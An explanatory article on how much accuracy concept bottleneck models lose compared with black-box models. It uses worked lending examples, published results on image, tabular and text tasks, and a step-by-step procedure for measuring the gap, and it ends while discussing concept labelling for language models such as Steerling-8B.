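# How much accuracy concept bottleneck models give up, and when hiring, lending and law can accept the loss

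## What a concept bottleneck is and what its accuracy is compared with

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first estimates a short list of concepts people have named in advance, such as "stable income" or "bone spur", and then predicts the outcome from those estimates alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and present form, but it cites face and animal recognition systems from 2009 that already worked this way. Neural networks that predicted the answer directly from the image soon outperformed those earlier systems.

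Those networks are black-box models. Their internal steps have no assigned human meaning, so a refused loan applicant has nothing in them to dispute. With a bottleneck model, she can dispute a concept score, for example by showing that her income is steady when the model scored it as unstable. But a bottleneck model cannot use information in the input that its concepts don't cover, while a black box can. The resulting difference in performance is the accuracy gap, and its size depends a good deal on which black box is used for comparison.

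### Two stages and a loan

A function g turns the input x into k concept scores, ĉ = g(x), and a second function f turns the scores into a decision, ŷ = f(ĉ). Usually g is a large neural network that nobody can read, and f is small. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on these models and found that f is by far most often linear, meaning a weighted sum of the concept scores. A person can therefore see how a CBM gets from the concept scores to the decision, but not how it gets the scores from the input.

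Suppose a bank trains g to read an applicant's statements and letters and score four concepts between 0 and 1. Then f multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and the bank lends if the total is above zero.

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution | Contribution after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable income | 0.9 | +2.0 | +1.80 | +1.80 |
| High existing debt | 0.8 | −3.0 | −2.40 | 0 |
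| Recent missed payment | 0.1 | −2.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Three months' savings | 0.4 | +1.0 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Total | | | −0.45 (refuse) | +1.95 (lend) |

The usual logistic formula, 1 / (1 + e^−total), converts −0.45 into a 39 percent chance of repayment. Suppose the applicant then produces a letter showing that she cleared the debt last month. The loan officer sets the debt score to 0, which raises the total to 1.95 and the chance of repayment to 88 percent, so the loan is approved without any retraining. The table also shows that a perfect income score would have left her at −0.25, still refused, while a full savings score would have raised her to +0.15, just above the threshold for approval.

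When the officer changes the first score, the other three stay the same. A standard CBM treats the concepts as independent of one another once it has seen the input. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that correcting one concept therefore gives the model no information about the rest. A human officer might wonder whether the applicant had emptied her savings to clear the debt, but the model does not adjust its other scores for that possibility.

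A bottleneck loses no accuracy only if the concepts contain everything in the input that bears on the outcome. Suppose the statements also show that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month. None of the four concepts covers that, so the model either loses the fact or encodes it in the score for another concept, a fault called leakage. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) tests for leakage on bird photographs.

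### Which inputs need a concept layer

A lender's database often needs no g at all, because its columns already have names, such as income, age of the oldest account and number of missed payments. Several older kinds of model work on such tables directly. A scorecard gives each fact a few points and converts the total into a risk. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints one in full, with five lines on age and past arrests, each worth one point up or down, and totals from −1 to 4 that stand for a risk of rearrest between 11.9 and 95.3 percent. A rule list is a chain of if-then-else statements; Rudin's example has three rules. A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one curve per input, s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + sₖ(xₖ), and anyone can plot the curves. These constraints seem to reduce accuracy only slightly on tables. Doohan, Kook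 and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, gathered 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found no consistent winner, though the networks tended to do better with more data and more predictors. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested a GAM with extra terms for pairs of inputs on 300 tables, and it ranked in the top third of some 30 models. But a curve that can be plotted may still be hard to check. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the pair terms in such models are often so jagged that practitioners cannot compare them with what they know of the field.

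None of this helps with a photograph, because a GAM over pixels would have one curve for the brightness of each pixel, and radiologists can't say how a single pixel should affect a diagnosis. Words in a CV or a case file have nearly the same problem. "Led" means different things in "led a team of nine" and "was led to believe", so a fixed weight for the word tells a reader almost nothing. The concept layer supplies the kind of named columns that a table already has. Koh and colleagues liken it to the older practice of feature engineering, except that g learns to recognise "bone spur" from labelled examples, where an engineer would have written a formula by hand.

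The original method needs someone to label every concept on every training example, which is expensive. Some newer systems instead use a language model to propose the concepts and an image-and-text model to score them. Knab and colleagues report that more than 80 percent of the papers they surveyed deal with images only, so anyone considering a CBM for CVs or legal files has much less direct evidence to go on.

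### Three ways to train it

Each training example is a triple (x, c, y) of an input, its true concept labels and its true outcome. The concept loss, L_C, measures how far the predicted concepts are from the true ones, summed over all k concepts. The task loss, L_Y, measures how far the decision is from the true outcome. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the two losses, each summed over the training examples.

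Independent training fits the two parts separately:

choose g to minimise Σ L_C(g(x), c), and choose f to minimise Σ L_Y(f(c), y)

Here f learns from the true concepts, so in the loan example its weights would reflect how actual debt affects repayment. In use, f receives g's predictions instead, so after training on debts marked 0 or 1 it may be given a value such as 0.8. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes the resulting trade-off, in which the concepts stay closest to their human meaning but the model tends to perform worse.

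Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f to what g actually produces:

choose f to minimise Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

Now f can allow for the weaknesses of g. If g is bad at spotting missed payments, f can give that score less weight.

Joint training fits both at once:

choose f and g to minimise Σ [ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_C(g(x), c) ]

The weight λ (lambda) works as an exchange rate between the two losses. At λ = 0.01, training will accept a concept loss one full unit worse in return for any improvement in task loss greater than 0.01. As λ shrinks towards zero the concept labels stop mattering and the result is an ordinary black box, while a very large λ approximates the sequential scheme. Koh and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one with the highest task accuracy among models whose concept accuracy stayed high, which came to 1 for grading knee x-rays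 and 0.01 for identifying birds. (The two numbers are not comparable with each other, since the x-ray task predicts a grade and the bird task picks a species, and the losses have different scales.)

In joint training, the task loss also updates g, so it can change what the concepts represent. If a slightly distorted version of "high existing debt" predicts default better than the accurate version, the model will drift towards the distorted one, and it will drift further when λ is smaller. A joint model's task accuracy therefore means little unless its concept accuracy is reported too.

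Developers also choose the form in which f receives the concept predictions. A "hard" CBM passes on only yes or no for each concept, and a "soft" one, like the loan example, passes on graded scores. For classification, Koh and colleagues gave f the logit, the raw number behind each probability, in their sequential and joint models. They suspect that converting the logit to a probability first makes training harder.

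### A bottleneck compared with an explanation added afterwards

A bank that does not want to rebuild its black-box model can keep it and use a separate method to explain its decisions after they are made, which is called post-hoc explanation. Two widely used methods are SHAP, which splits a single prediction into a share for each input, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour around one case.

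Rudin objects to all such methods partly on logical grounds. If an explanation matched the black box everywhere, it would be the same model, and the bank would not need the original. The two must therefore differ somewhere, and an explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for one person in ten. Even when the outputs agree, the explanation can give a false reason. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, without using race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so an explanation that cites race could still imitate the model's predictions well.

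Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, added up the effects that an explanation assigns to each input and checked how well the sum reproduced the black box's output on new cases. Across 13 real datasets and four kinds of model, the sums built from SHAP accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in that output, and those built from LIME for 54 percent. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because no sum of separate effects can express an interaction between inputs. But a person reading such an explanation does roughly the same addition, so the test seems fair for this purpose.

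A language model's written reasons have a similar weakness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard training does nothing to tie the stated reasoning to the computation that produced the answer, and that two equally accurate models can give contradictory explanations for the same input.

Given the four scores and weights from the loan example, the applicant or a regulator can redo the sum, compare each score with the facts, and work out how a different score would have changed the result. They cannot check how g got 0.8 from the bank statements, and the arithmetic does not prove that the score called "high existing debt" measures only debt. Madsen and colleagues distinguish a score's contribution, which is exact in an additive bottleneck, from its name, which may still be wrong.

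With a post-hoc explanation, the outsider can check whether the cited facts are true, but she can't check whether the decision depended on them unless she can run the black box herself. Even full access may not be enough when the explanation uses concepts. Koh and colleagues note that one can train a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept in a network's internal activity, and still not know how to change that concept alone to see whether the decision changes. The bottleneck's advantage depends on the bank handing over the scores and the weights.

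### Accuracy, AUC and the size of a gap

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's decision matches the true outcome, and error is the remaining share. For a CBM, this is called task accuracy to distinguish it from concept accuracy, the share of concept predictions that match the concept labels. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. When the outcome is a grade on a scale, researchers usually report the root mean squared error, which is roughly how far a typical prediction is from the true grade, in units of that scale.

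Accuracy makes a model look better than it is when one outcome is rare. If 5 percent of borrowers default, a model that approves everyone is right 95 percent of the time, even though it can't tell who will default. The same problem arises when a concept is rare. AUC avoids it by measuring the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, while one that approves everyone has an AUC of 0.5, the same as chance. In Selbæk and Hammer's tests, the average AUC was 0.917 for the black boxes, 0.900 for an additive model fitted directly to the data, and 0.883 for a plain linear model.

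Gaps in accuracy are given in percentage points, which are easy to misread as percentages. If a black box is right 90 percent of the time and a CBM 88 percent, the gap is 2 points. The CBM's accuracy is only 2.2 percent lower than the black box's, but it makes 20 percent more errors, 12 in 100 instead of 10. The same 2-point gap doubles the errors if the black box is 98 percent accurate, and raises them by 5 percent if it is 60 percent accurate. In each case the CBM makes 1,000 more mistakes in 50,000 applications, which is often the more useful figure for someone deciding whether to accept the loss. This is a net figure, since the CBM may get 5 cases in 100 wrong that the black box got right, and 3 right that the black box got wrong.

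A difference in AUC is naturally judged against how far a model scores above 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. Selbæk and Hammer's black boxes and their additive model differ by 0.017, which is about 4 percent of the black boxes' margin over 0.5.

### Choosing a fair black box

Most image models start from a backbone, a general-purpose network that turns pixels into features, and the choice of backbone can affect accuracy as much as the bottleneck does. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), a CBM identified birds with 70.8 percent accuracy on a backbone called Inception and 68.3 percent on a smaller one, ResNet18. Someone who compared the ResNet18 version with a black box on Inception would mistakenly attribute those 2.5 points to the bottleneck. The backbone doesn't always matter this much. A later variant of the design varied by only 1.3 points across three backbones, but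 finding that out requires running the comparison. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) addresses the problem by comparing each CBM with a simple linear classifier on the same backbone.

Koh and colleagues compared their concept bottleneck model (CBM) with three controls. The "standard" model has the same network, including the narrow layer, but is trained without the concept labels. A second control also removes the narrow layer, which separates the effect of the architecture from the effect of the labels. The third, a "multitask" model, learns to predict the concepts as an additional task but makes its decision directly from the image. It is arguably the strictest comparison because it learns from the same concept labels as the CBM, while a black box trained without them has less data to learn from.

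Tuning effort is the easiest part of a comparison to get wrong, because it rarely shows in the final table. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021) properly tuned the plain baselines that earlier work on small image datasets had used. Their accuracy rose by about 12, 6 and 18 points over the published figures, while the newly proposed methods gained much less from the same tuning. A black box tuned as poorly as those baselines originally were could hide almost any accuracy gap between it and a concept bottleneck model. The bias can also favor the black box. Rudin objects to comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and concluding that interpretable models are inaccurate. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) recommends giving every model the same tuning and computing budget.

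Even a well-matched black box can be poor at the task, which can make the accuracy gap look small. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports gaps in percentage points against a black-box "teacher" on six image datasets. The gaps narrowed for every method on only one of them, a set of skin lesion images on which the teacher itself was weak. It therefore helps to check the black box's own accuracy before interpreting the gap.

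## Measuring the loss on image tasks and finding its causes

Koh and colleagues compared CBMs with a black box on two image tasks. The CBMs were 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points less accurate at identifying bird species, depending on the training scheme. On knee x-rays, CBMs trained jointly or sequentially graded arthritis slightly better than the black box, and those trained independently did about as well as it did.

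The bird task has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and its concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The x-ray task has 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 patients. The model uses ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3.

| Model | Bird error | X-ray error (RMSE, in grades) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard black box | 17.5% ± 0.8 | 0.441 ± 0.006 |
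| Black box without the narrow layer | 17.3% ± 0.3 | 0.443 ± 0.008 |
| Multitask black box | 16.2% ± 0.2 | 0.425 ± 0.010 |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% ± 0.6 | 0.418 ± 0.004 |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% ± 0.6 | 0.418 ± 0.004 |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% ± 1.2 | 0.435 ± 0.024 |

The ± figures are two standard deviations across runs with different random seeds. The first two rows are almost the same, so narrowing a layer to 112 or 10 units did no damage by itself. The loss on birds came from forcing those units to match the concepts.

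The bottleneck compares less favorably with the multitask model, which also learns from the concept labels, than with a model trained without them. The joint bird model trails the multitask model by 3.7 points instead of 2.4. On x-rays, the bottleneck's lead shrinks from 0.023 of a grade to 0.007, which is within the multitask model's own variation between runs. Most of the x-ray advantage therefore seems to come from the extra labels rather than the bottleneck.

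Joint training recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy that sequential training lost on bird images. Because joint training can alter the concepts, it is unclear whether the recovered accuracy still depends on their intended meanings.

These 2020 scores come from older networks, so they poorly predict how much accuracy a CBM would lose today. They still help identify the causes of the loss, because the two tasks differ in ways that affect the accuracy gap.

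### Where the accuracy goes

A bottleneck loses accuracy when its concepts leave out something relevant. The knee concepts leave out very little, since radiologists use them to assign the grade. The concept labels also depend partly on the grade, because the study that collected the x-rays assessed most of these concepts only in participants who had reached a threshold grade in at least one knee, and the researchers set them to zero for everyone else. This makes x-ray grading an unusually favourable case, whereas no comparable list of concepts defines whether a borrower will repay.

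Omission can't explain the loss on birds either. The original attribute labels came from crowdworkers who often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows in the data had black wings, every crow got black wings. Each species therefore has one pattern of 112 answers. Unless two species share a pattern, a weighted sum of the true answers is enough to identify the species perfectly.

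That leaves errors in predicting the concepts. The sequential and independent models got 3.4 percent of attributes wrong, or almost four per photograph. With 200 species, many of them similar, four errors can easily make a bird's predicted attributes closer to those of another species.

Adding concepts to cover an omission can make these errors worse. The x-ray data originally had 18 clinical concepts, and Koh and colleagues dropped eight that were absent from at least 95 percent of the training data. The model had too few positive examples to learn them, and including them made the predicted grade less accurate. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes the accuracy gap in general to the fact that most concepts are rare and networks learn rare concepts badly.

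The final layer can also be too simple. A weighted sum moves the decision in only one direction as a concept score rises, so it can't account for a concept that is bad at both extremes or one that matters only when another is present.

*Concept bottleneck models for interpretable variable star classification with Gaia DR3* (Yin, 2026) reports a test that isolates this cause. The task was to sort 18,000 stars of varying brightness into six types, using 12 measurements from a space telescope's catalogue, such as the period of the variation and the star's colour. These measurements are the concepts, so no network has to predict them from an image, and every model in the comparison receives the same information.

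| Model, all using the same 12 measurements | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CBM with a linear final layer | 90.67% |
| CBM with a small neural network as final layer | 94.41% |
| Ordinary neural network, somewhat wider | 95.84% |
| Concept embeddings, each computed from all 12 measurements | 97.13% |
| Concept embeddings, each computed from its own measurement | 99.12% |
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 99.81% |

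The linear layer scores 3.7 points lower than the small network and 9.1 points lower than XGBoost. Yin describes the 5.4-point gap between the small network and XGBoost as the loss accepted to guarantee that the model depends only on named quantities. That interpretation is hard to accept because XGBoost uses the same 12 named quantities and nothing else. The gap instead reflects how well the two kinds of model fit tabular data, and Yin did not search exhaustively for the best settings.

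Some of the trees' lead may come from gaps in the catalogue. One measurement was unavailable for three of the six star types, and the dataset has the constant 5.0 in its place. Decision trees split on exact thresholds, so they can easily exploit a constant like that.

A linear layer is sometimes good enough. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) replaces the weighted sum with boosted trees, then breaks the trees down into one readable curve per concept. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the linear version and the version with curves both reached 96 percent accuracy with a budget of ten effective concepts. How much accuracy a linear layer loses depends on the task, and a developer can easily measure the loss by swapping only the final layer.

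### When a bottleneck should beat a black box

Koh and colleagues also worked out a simple case in which the bottleneck has the advantage. The input X consists of d numbers. The k concepts are linear functions of the input plus noise, and the outcome is a linear function of the concepts plus more noise:

C = XB + noise with variance σ_C², and Y = Cb + noise with variance σ_Y²

The standard model is a single linear regression from X to Y. The independent bottleneck is a regression from X to C followed by another from C to Y. Each model's excess error is its mean squared error minus that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples grows, the ratio of the two obeys

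excess error of bottleneck / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

The standard model estimates d weights from outcomes that contain both kinds of noise. The bottleneck model learns to predict concepts from inputs using concept labels, which contain only the concept noise, and uses the noisy outcomes to estimate only k weights. It therefore does best when there are few concepts relative to inputs and the concept labels are less noisy than the outcomes.

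With 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts, an outcome noise variance of 4 and a concept noise variance of 1, the bound is (0.04 + 1) / 5, or 0.21, so the bottleneck has at most about a fifth of the standard model's excess error. Swapping the two variances raises the bound to 0.80, and most of the advantage is gone.

The right-hand side can never exceed 1, because this setup has no more concepts than inputs, so the bottleneck does no worse than the standard model. This result assumes that the concepts capture everything in the input that bears on the outcome. If they omit something, the bottleneck has an extra error that no amount of data removes, and the standard model overtakes it given enough data. The proof also gives the bottleneck two separate datasets of n examples each, while the standard model gets only one.

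Even where the assumptions hold, the bottleneck's advantage matters mainly when data are scarce. The standard model's excess error is d(σ_C² + σ_Y²) / (n − d − 1). In the example this is about 5 with 2,000 training examples and 0.05 with 101,000, so with the larger set a bottleneck can remove very little error. The x-ray results fit this pattern. A sequential CBM trained on roughly a quarter of the data did about as well as the standard model trained on all of it. On birds, where the model needs 112 concepts and predicts them with errors, the sequential and independent models did worse than the standard one at every amount of data.

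### Recovering accuracy by letting more through

In their survey, Knab and colleagues count 2 papers on CBMs for 2020 and 50 for 2025. The methods for recovering accuracy differ mainly in how much information they let bypass the named concepts.

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2023) starts from a finished black box. For each concept, the method finds a direction in the network's internal features that separates examples with the concept from examples without it. The position of a new image along that direction is its concept score, and a small final layer turns the scores into a decision. A hybrid version then adds a residual term:

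ŷ = f(ĉ) + r(z)

Here z is the black box's internal features, and r is a second predictor fitted to whatever f leaves unexplained. The paper claims that this kind of conversion works on any network without sacrificing performance. The residual term r nearly guarantees this, because it can use everything the black box used. But r also lets information bypass the concepts, so if a bank used such a model, an applicant could correct every concept score and still be refused because of r.

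Concept embedding models, which date from 2022, instead use several numbers to represent each concept. The network learns two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and passes on a blend of them weighted by the concept's predicted probability. The final layer might receive eight or sixteen numbers for "high existing debt" rather than one. Yin adapted the idea to the star measurements, with eight numbers per concept, and accuracy rose from 94.41 to 97.13 percent.

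In that version each vector is computed from all 12 measurements, so the vector labelled "period" can also contain information about the star's colour. Yin's other variant, which uses four numbers per concept and computes each vector from its own measurement alone, scored higher still, at 99.12 percent. On this dataset, most of the gain came from giving each concept a more flexible representation and needed no mixing between concepts. Yin rates both variants as only partly interpretable, since an astronomer can't read or correct a four-number vector the way she can a period in days.

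An invertible mapping removes the loss altogether. Wang, Popel and Sulam (2025), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Zero Performance Loss*, transform a black box's internal features into concept scores in a way that one can exactly undo, and the black box's predictions stay the same. The linear case shows why. If the black box computes ŷ = Wz and the concept scores are c = Az, with A invertible, then

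ŷ = (WA⁻¹)c

which is a weighted sum of concept scores with the same output as before. The gap is zero by construction, on any task and with any concept names. A zero obtained this way is no evidence that the concepts are sufficient for the task. An invertible linear map also needs as many scores as the network has internal features, often hundreds or thousands, and all the information that no concept describes has to sit somewhere among them.

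*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) does something similar for CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. The method trains a projection into concept space, penalising it for failing to preserve CLIP's own similarities, and the paper reports minimal accuracy loss on five benchmarks. The same reservation applies less strongly here because the projection is only approximately reversible.

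### Recovering accuracy while keeping the bottleneck

Label-free CBMs get their concepts from a language model instead of human labellers. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, the original 2023 version filters out poor concepts, then trains a new layer on a frozen backbone to reproduce CLIP's scores for how well each remaining concept matches each image. A sparse linear layer, with most of its weights at zero, makes the decision.

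*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* compares its own newer method with that original and with LaBo, another design that gets its concepts from a language model:

| Dataset | Label-free CBM | LaBo | Newer method (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 200 species | 74.31% | 81.00% | 86.73% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 kinds of object | 65.13% | 86.82% | 92.50% |
| Places365, 365 kinds of scene | 43.68% | not reported | 54.64% |
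| ImageNet, 1,000 kinds of object | 71.95% | 83.97% | 81.56% |

Part of the improvement comes from better backbones rather than better bottlenecks. The newer method uses the best backbone available for each dataset, while the older figures come from the original papers. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a plain linear classifier that uses no concepts improves from 91.30 percent with ResNet, an older backbone, to 96.56 percent with the newer Perception Encoder.

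The paper's comparisons with a linear classifier on the same backbone are more informative. When SigLIP, an image-and-text model, supplied the concept scores, the accuracy gap on ImageNet100 was 1.2 points with a ResNet backbone and 0.4 with Perception Encoder. With a different scoring model, SAIL, the gaps were 5.7 and 3.0 points. The choice of scoring model is separate from the choice of concepts, yet it changed the gap by up to 4.5 points, so a test with SAIL alone would have made the loss from using concepts look large.

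Distillation is meant to close the accuracy gap without adding a path around the concepts. A black-box "teacher", here a linear classifier on the same backbone, produces a score for every class on each training image. These scores carry more information than the correct label. For example, a photograph of a wolf might score high for wolf, fairly high for husky and near zero for teapot. The CBM's final layer then learns to match both the true labels and the teacher's scores. The teacher is not used after training, so the CBM's decisions depend only on the concept scores.

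In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, distillation raised accuracy on ImageNet100 from 82.27 to 85.47 percent, compared with 91.30 for the teacher. On Places365, it raised accuracy from 33.64 to 35.44 percent, compared with 47.33 for the teacher. Distillation therefore closed about 35 percent of the gap on ImageNet100 and 13 percent on Places365. It changes only how the final layer learns, and no final layer can recover information missing from the concept scores, so most of the remaining loss probably comes from the scores themselves.

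*AnyBottle* uses its teacher to choose the concepts. It starts from a pool of several thousand candidates found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild the backbone's features from a small number of active units. Each unit is a candidate concept with no name yet. The method then works in rounds:

1. Fit the teacher's outputs as well as possible using the concepts chosen so far.
2. Find the images with the largest remaining error, and the parts of those images that influence the teacher's decision but not the bottleneck's.
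3. Among the candidates active in those parts, add the one that best accounts for the remaining error.

Selection stops when the bottleneck is close enough to the teacher or further rounds bring no improvement. An automated agent names the chosen concepts only after selection ends. The gaps below are differences in balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, between the bottleneck and a black box on the same backbone. Each gap is averaged over three seeds.

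| Images | Concepts kept | Gap in points (CBM minus black box) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten easily distinguished object classes | 34 | +0.3 ± 0.6 |
| Ten dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 ± 0.3 |
| Fifteen types of machine | 110 | +0.3 ± 0.4 |
| Twenty animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 ± 0.1 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 166 | +1.1 ± 0.4 |
| Seven kinds of skin lesion | 447 | −2.2 ± 0.2 |

The accuracy gap here depends much more on which concepts the model has than on how many. When the researchers added concepts at random instead of selecting them, the average gap grew from 0.4 to 2.1 points, even though the bottlenecks were larger. On skin lesions, it grew from 2.2 to 11.7 points with a similar number of concepts.

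These are the best matched-backbone results among the methods that keep a narrow bottleneck, and they suggest that the loss on ordinary photographs can now be 2 points or less. But the method has two drawbacks for a lender or an employer. It copies the teacher, so if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck will too. It also picks concepts because they predict well and names them afterwards. If a regulator requires decisions to rest on a particular list of lawful criteria, the concepts are fixed in advance, and the loss will be larger than the table shows.

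### The price on a small clinical dataset

Some organisations have a fixed list of criteria and limited data, and a study of sheep is in some ways closer to their position. In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) trained models to judge from a photograph of a sheep's face whether it is in pain. The eight concepts come from veterinary researchers' existing scale and describe states of the ears, eyes and nose, such as "ear rotated" or "eye partly closed". Of the 484 sheep, 334 had no pain, 126 had moderate pain and 24 had severe pain.

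Answering "no pain" every time would be right for 69 percent of the sheep, so the study uses Cohen's kappa as its main measure:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the model's prediction matches the true label, and p_e is the share expected to match by chance, given how often each answer occurs. A model that always predicts "no pain" has a kappa of 0, and a perfect model has a kappa of 1.

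All the models used the same five-way split of the data, the same image encoder and the same training budget. The concept bottleneck reached a kappa of 0.524, compared with 0.578 for a model that used the clinical vocabulary but could also bypass it, and 0.609 for a plain black box. The bottleneck therefore lowered kappa by 0.05 relative to the bypass model and 0.09 relative to the black box. In plain accuracy, the concept bottleneck scored 80.4 percent and the black box 83.1 percent. This difference looks smaller because much of both models' accuracy comes from the healthy sheep.

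The estimate is rough. Kappa varied across the five parts of the data, with a standard deviation of 0.077 for the bottleneck and 0.046 for the black box, and the researchers don't claim that any single difference is statistically significant. The estimate also depends on which model the bottleneck is compared with. The best configuration in the study, a variant of the model with the bypass, reached 0.628, and measured against that, the loss would be 0.10.

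Part of the bottleneck's kappa also comes from sharing information between regions of the face before scoring them, so the score for the eye partly reflects the ears. Without that sharing, concept accuracy rose from 80.1 to 91.1 percent, but kappa fell to 0.446. If the eye score must describe only the eye, the loss relative to the black box is therefore 0.16, about twice the headline loss.

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán also warn against pooling accuracy across all the concepts. Their model's pooled accuracy was 80.1 percent, below the 86.9 percent that always naming the most common state for each region would score. But the model found 52.5 percent of rotated ears, which make up 9.1 percent of ears, and 58.7 percent of partly closed eyes, which make up 14.2 percent of eyes. Always naming the most common state would have found none of them. The model gave up some accuracy on the common states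 to detect the rare ones that indicate pain. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán recommend reporting how often the model finds each concept when it is present, along with how common that concept is.

### A procedure for measuring the gap

The results above vary with the backbone, the scoring model, the training time and the mix of cases, so a published gap is a weak guide to a new task. An organisation can measure its own gap as follows.

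1. **Match everything except the bottleneck.** Use the same data split and the same backbone for both models, and give both the same tuning. Train at least two black boxes on that backbone, one linear and one with a small neural network on top, and compare the CBM with the better one. Train for long enough. In the sheep study, a 40-epoch budget (40 passes through the training data) left all the variants in one comparison within 0.02 kappa of each other. Real differences appeared only at 150.

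2. **Fix the number of concepts before looking at the test results.** A reviewer can check 30 concepts by hand but not 3,000, and a large enough pool can restore accuracy whatever the concepts mean. It also helps to plot accuracy against the number of concepts. On three of its six image datasets, *AnyBottle* reached 90 percent of its final accuracy with 27 concepts or fewer. On skin lesions it needed 135.

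3. **Repeat the comparison and pair the results.** Train both models several times with different seeds or on different folds, which are rotating divisions of the data into training and test sets. Subtract one score from the other within each repeat, so that an unusually hard test set affects both models equally. Folds share most of their training data, so their scores are not independent. Yin applies a standard correction for this, which makes the margin of error one and a half times as wide with five folds.

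4. **Separate the causes.** This needs true concept labels on the test cases. Suppose the black box scores 90 percent, a flexible model given the true concepts scores 88, a weighted sum given the true concepts scores 87, and the full CBM scores 84. Then about 2 points come from missing concepts, 1 from the simple final layer and 3 from errors in predicting the concepts. Each has a different remedy. The method fails when the concept labels were derived from the answer, as with the birds, because the "true" concepts then give the outcome away.

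5. **Report each concept separately,** with its frequency, for the reason the sheep study gives.

6. **Break the gap down by outcome and by group of people.** With equal numbers of each star type, Yin's CBM trailed XGBoost by 5.4 points. Weighted by how common each type is in the sky, the gap in F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, fell to 1.6. Yin treats the smaller figure as the operationally relevant one, which is reasonable for a star catalogue. But it is small because two types make up over 90 percent of the stars and the CBM handles those well. On two rare types its F1 was only 86 and 87 percent. If the rare type were applicants with short credit histories, the average would hide the people who bear most of the loss.

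Subgroup results need more data than people tend to expect. In the earlier example, 5 new errors and 3 corrections in every 100 cases produced a 2-point gap. In a subgroup of 200 people, the standard error of that gap is also about 2 points, which is too large to distinguish the gap from zero. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take roughly 800 people.

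## Measuring the loss in language models

Lenders, employers and courts work mostly from text, such as bank letters, CVs and witness statements, so accuracy gaps measured on photographs are only a rough guide. When classifying short texts, a concept bottleneck model loses between 0 and about 5 percentage points of accuracy, depending mainly on how its developers obtained the concept labels. The loss is much less clear for general-purpose language models. Steerling-8B, the best-documented one with a concept layer, has two paths that bypass its named concepts, and its developer has not quantified the accuracy gap.

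### Labelling concepts in text

A bank could ask its loan officers to read old files and mark whether each applicant had a stable income. That is slow, and readers disagree, as the crowdworkers did about the birds. A language model can answer the same question for every file. Labelling 50,000 files for 30 concepts takes 1.5 million yes-or-no questions, which is manageable, but longer lists quickly add more. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* that labelling 560,000 texts for 476 concepts would take more than 266 million queries.

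They used a sentence-embedding model to turn each concept and document into a vector, with similar texts getting similar vectors. The label is the dot product of the two vectors. Labeling took about 1.6 hours on their largest datasets, while a language model needed 8.8 hours to label 1,000 texts.

Similarity measures what a text is about, but a lender needs to know what is true of the applicant. A letter stating that she has never missed a payment may well score high for "recent missed payment" because it mentions missed payments. Asking a language model directly whether she has recently missed a payment is better suited to this task.

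To train Steerling-8B, Guide Labs needed labels for 1.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). According to its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company had a language model attach free-form tags to 44 million passages, grouped the 14 million distinct tags into about 33,700 concepts, and trained a smaller model to label everything else. A judging model then rated the labels from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the passage). The original tags averaged 3.62. The smaller model's labels averaged 2.94 on passages it had not seen, just below the level defined as "moderately present". The judge was the same language model that had written the tags, though human raters scored small samples about 0.4 points higher. A concept gets the top rating when a passage explicitly discusses it, so these labels also record topics.

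The labeller marks only the concepts it finds in a passage, and Steerling's concept loss counts every unmarked concept as absent. If the labeller overlooks a mention of debt, the model is trained to predict that the passage doesn't mention debt.

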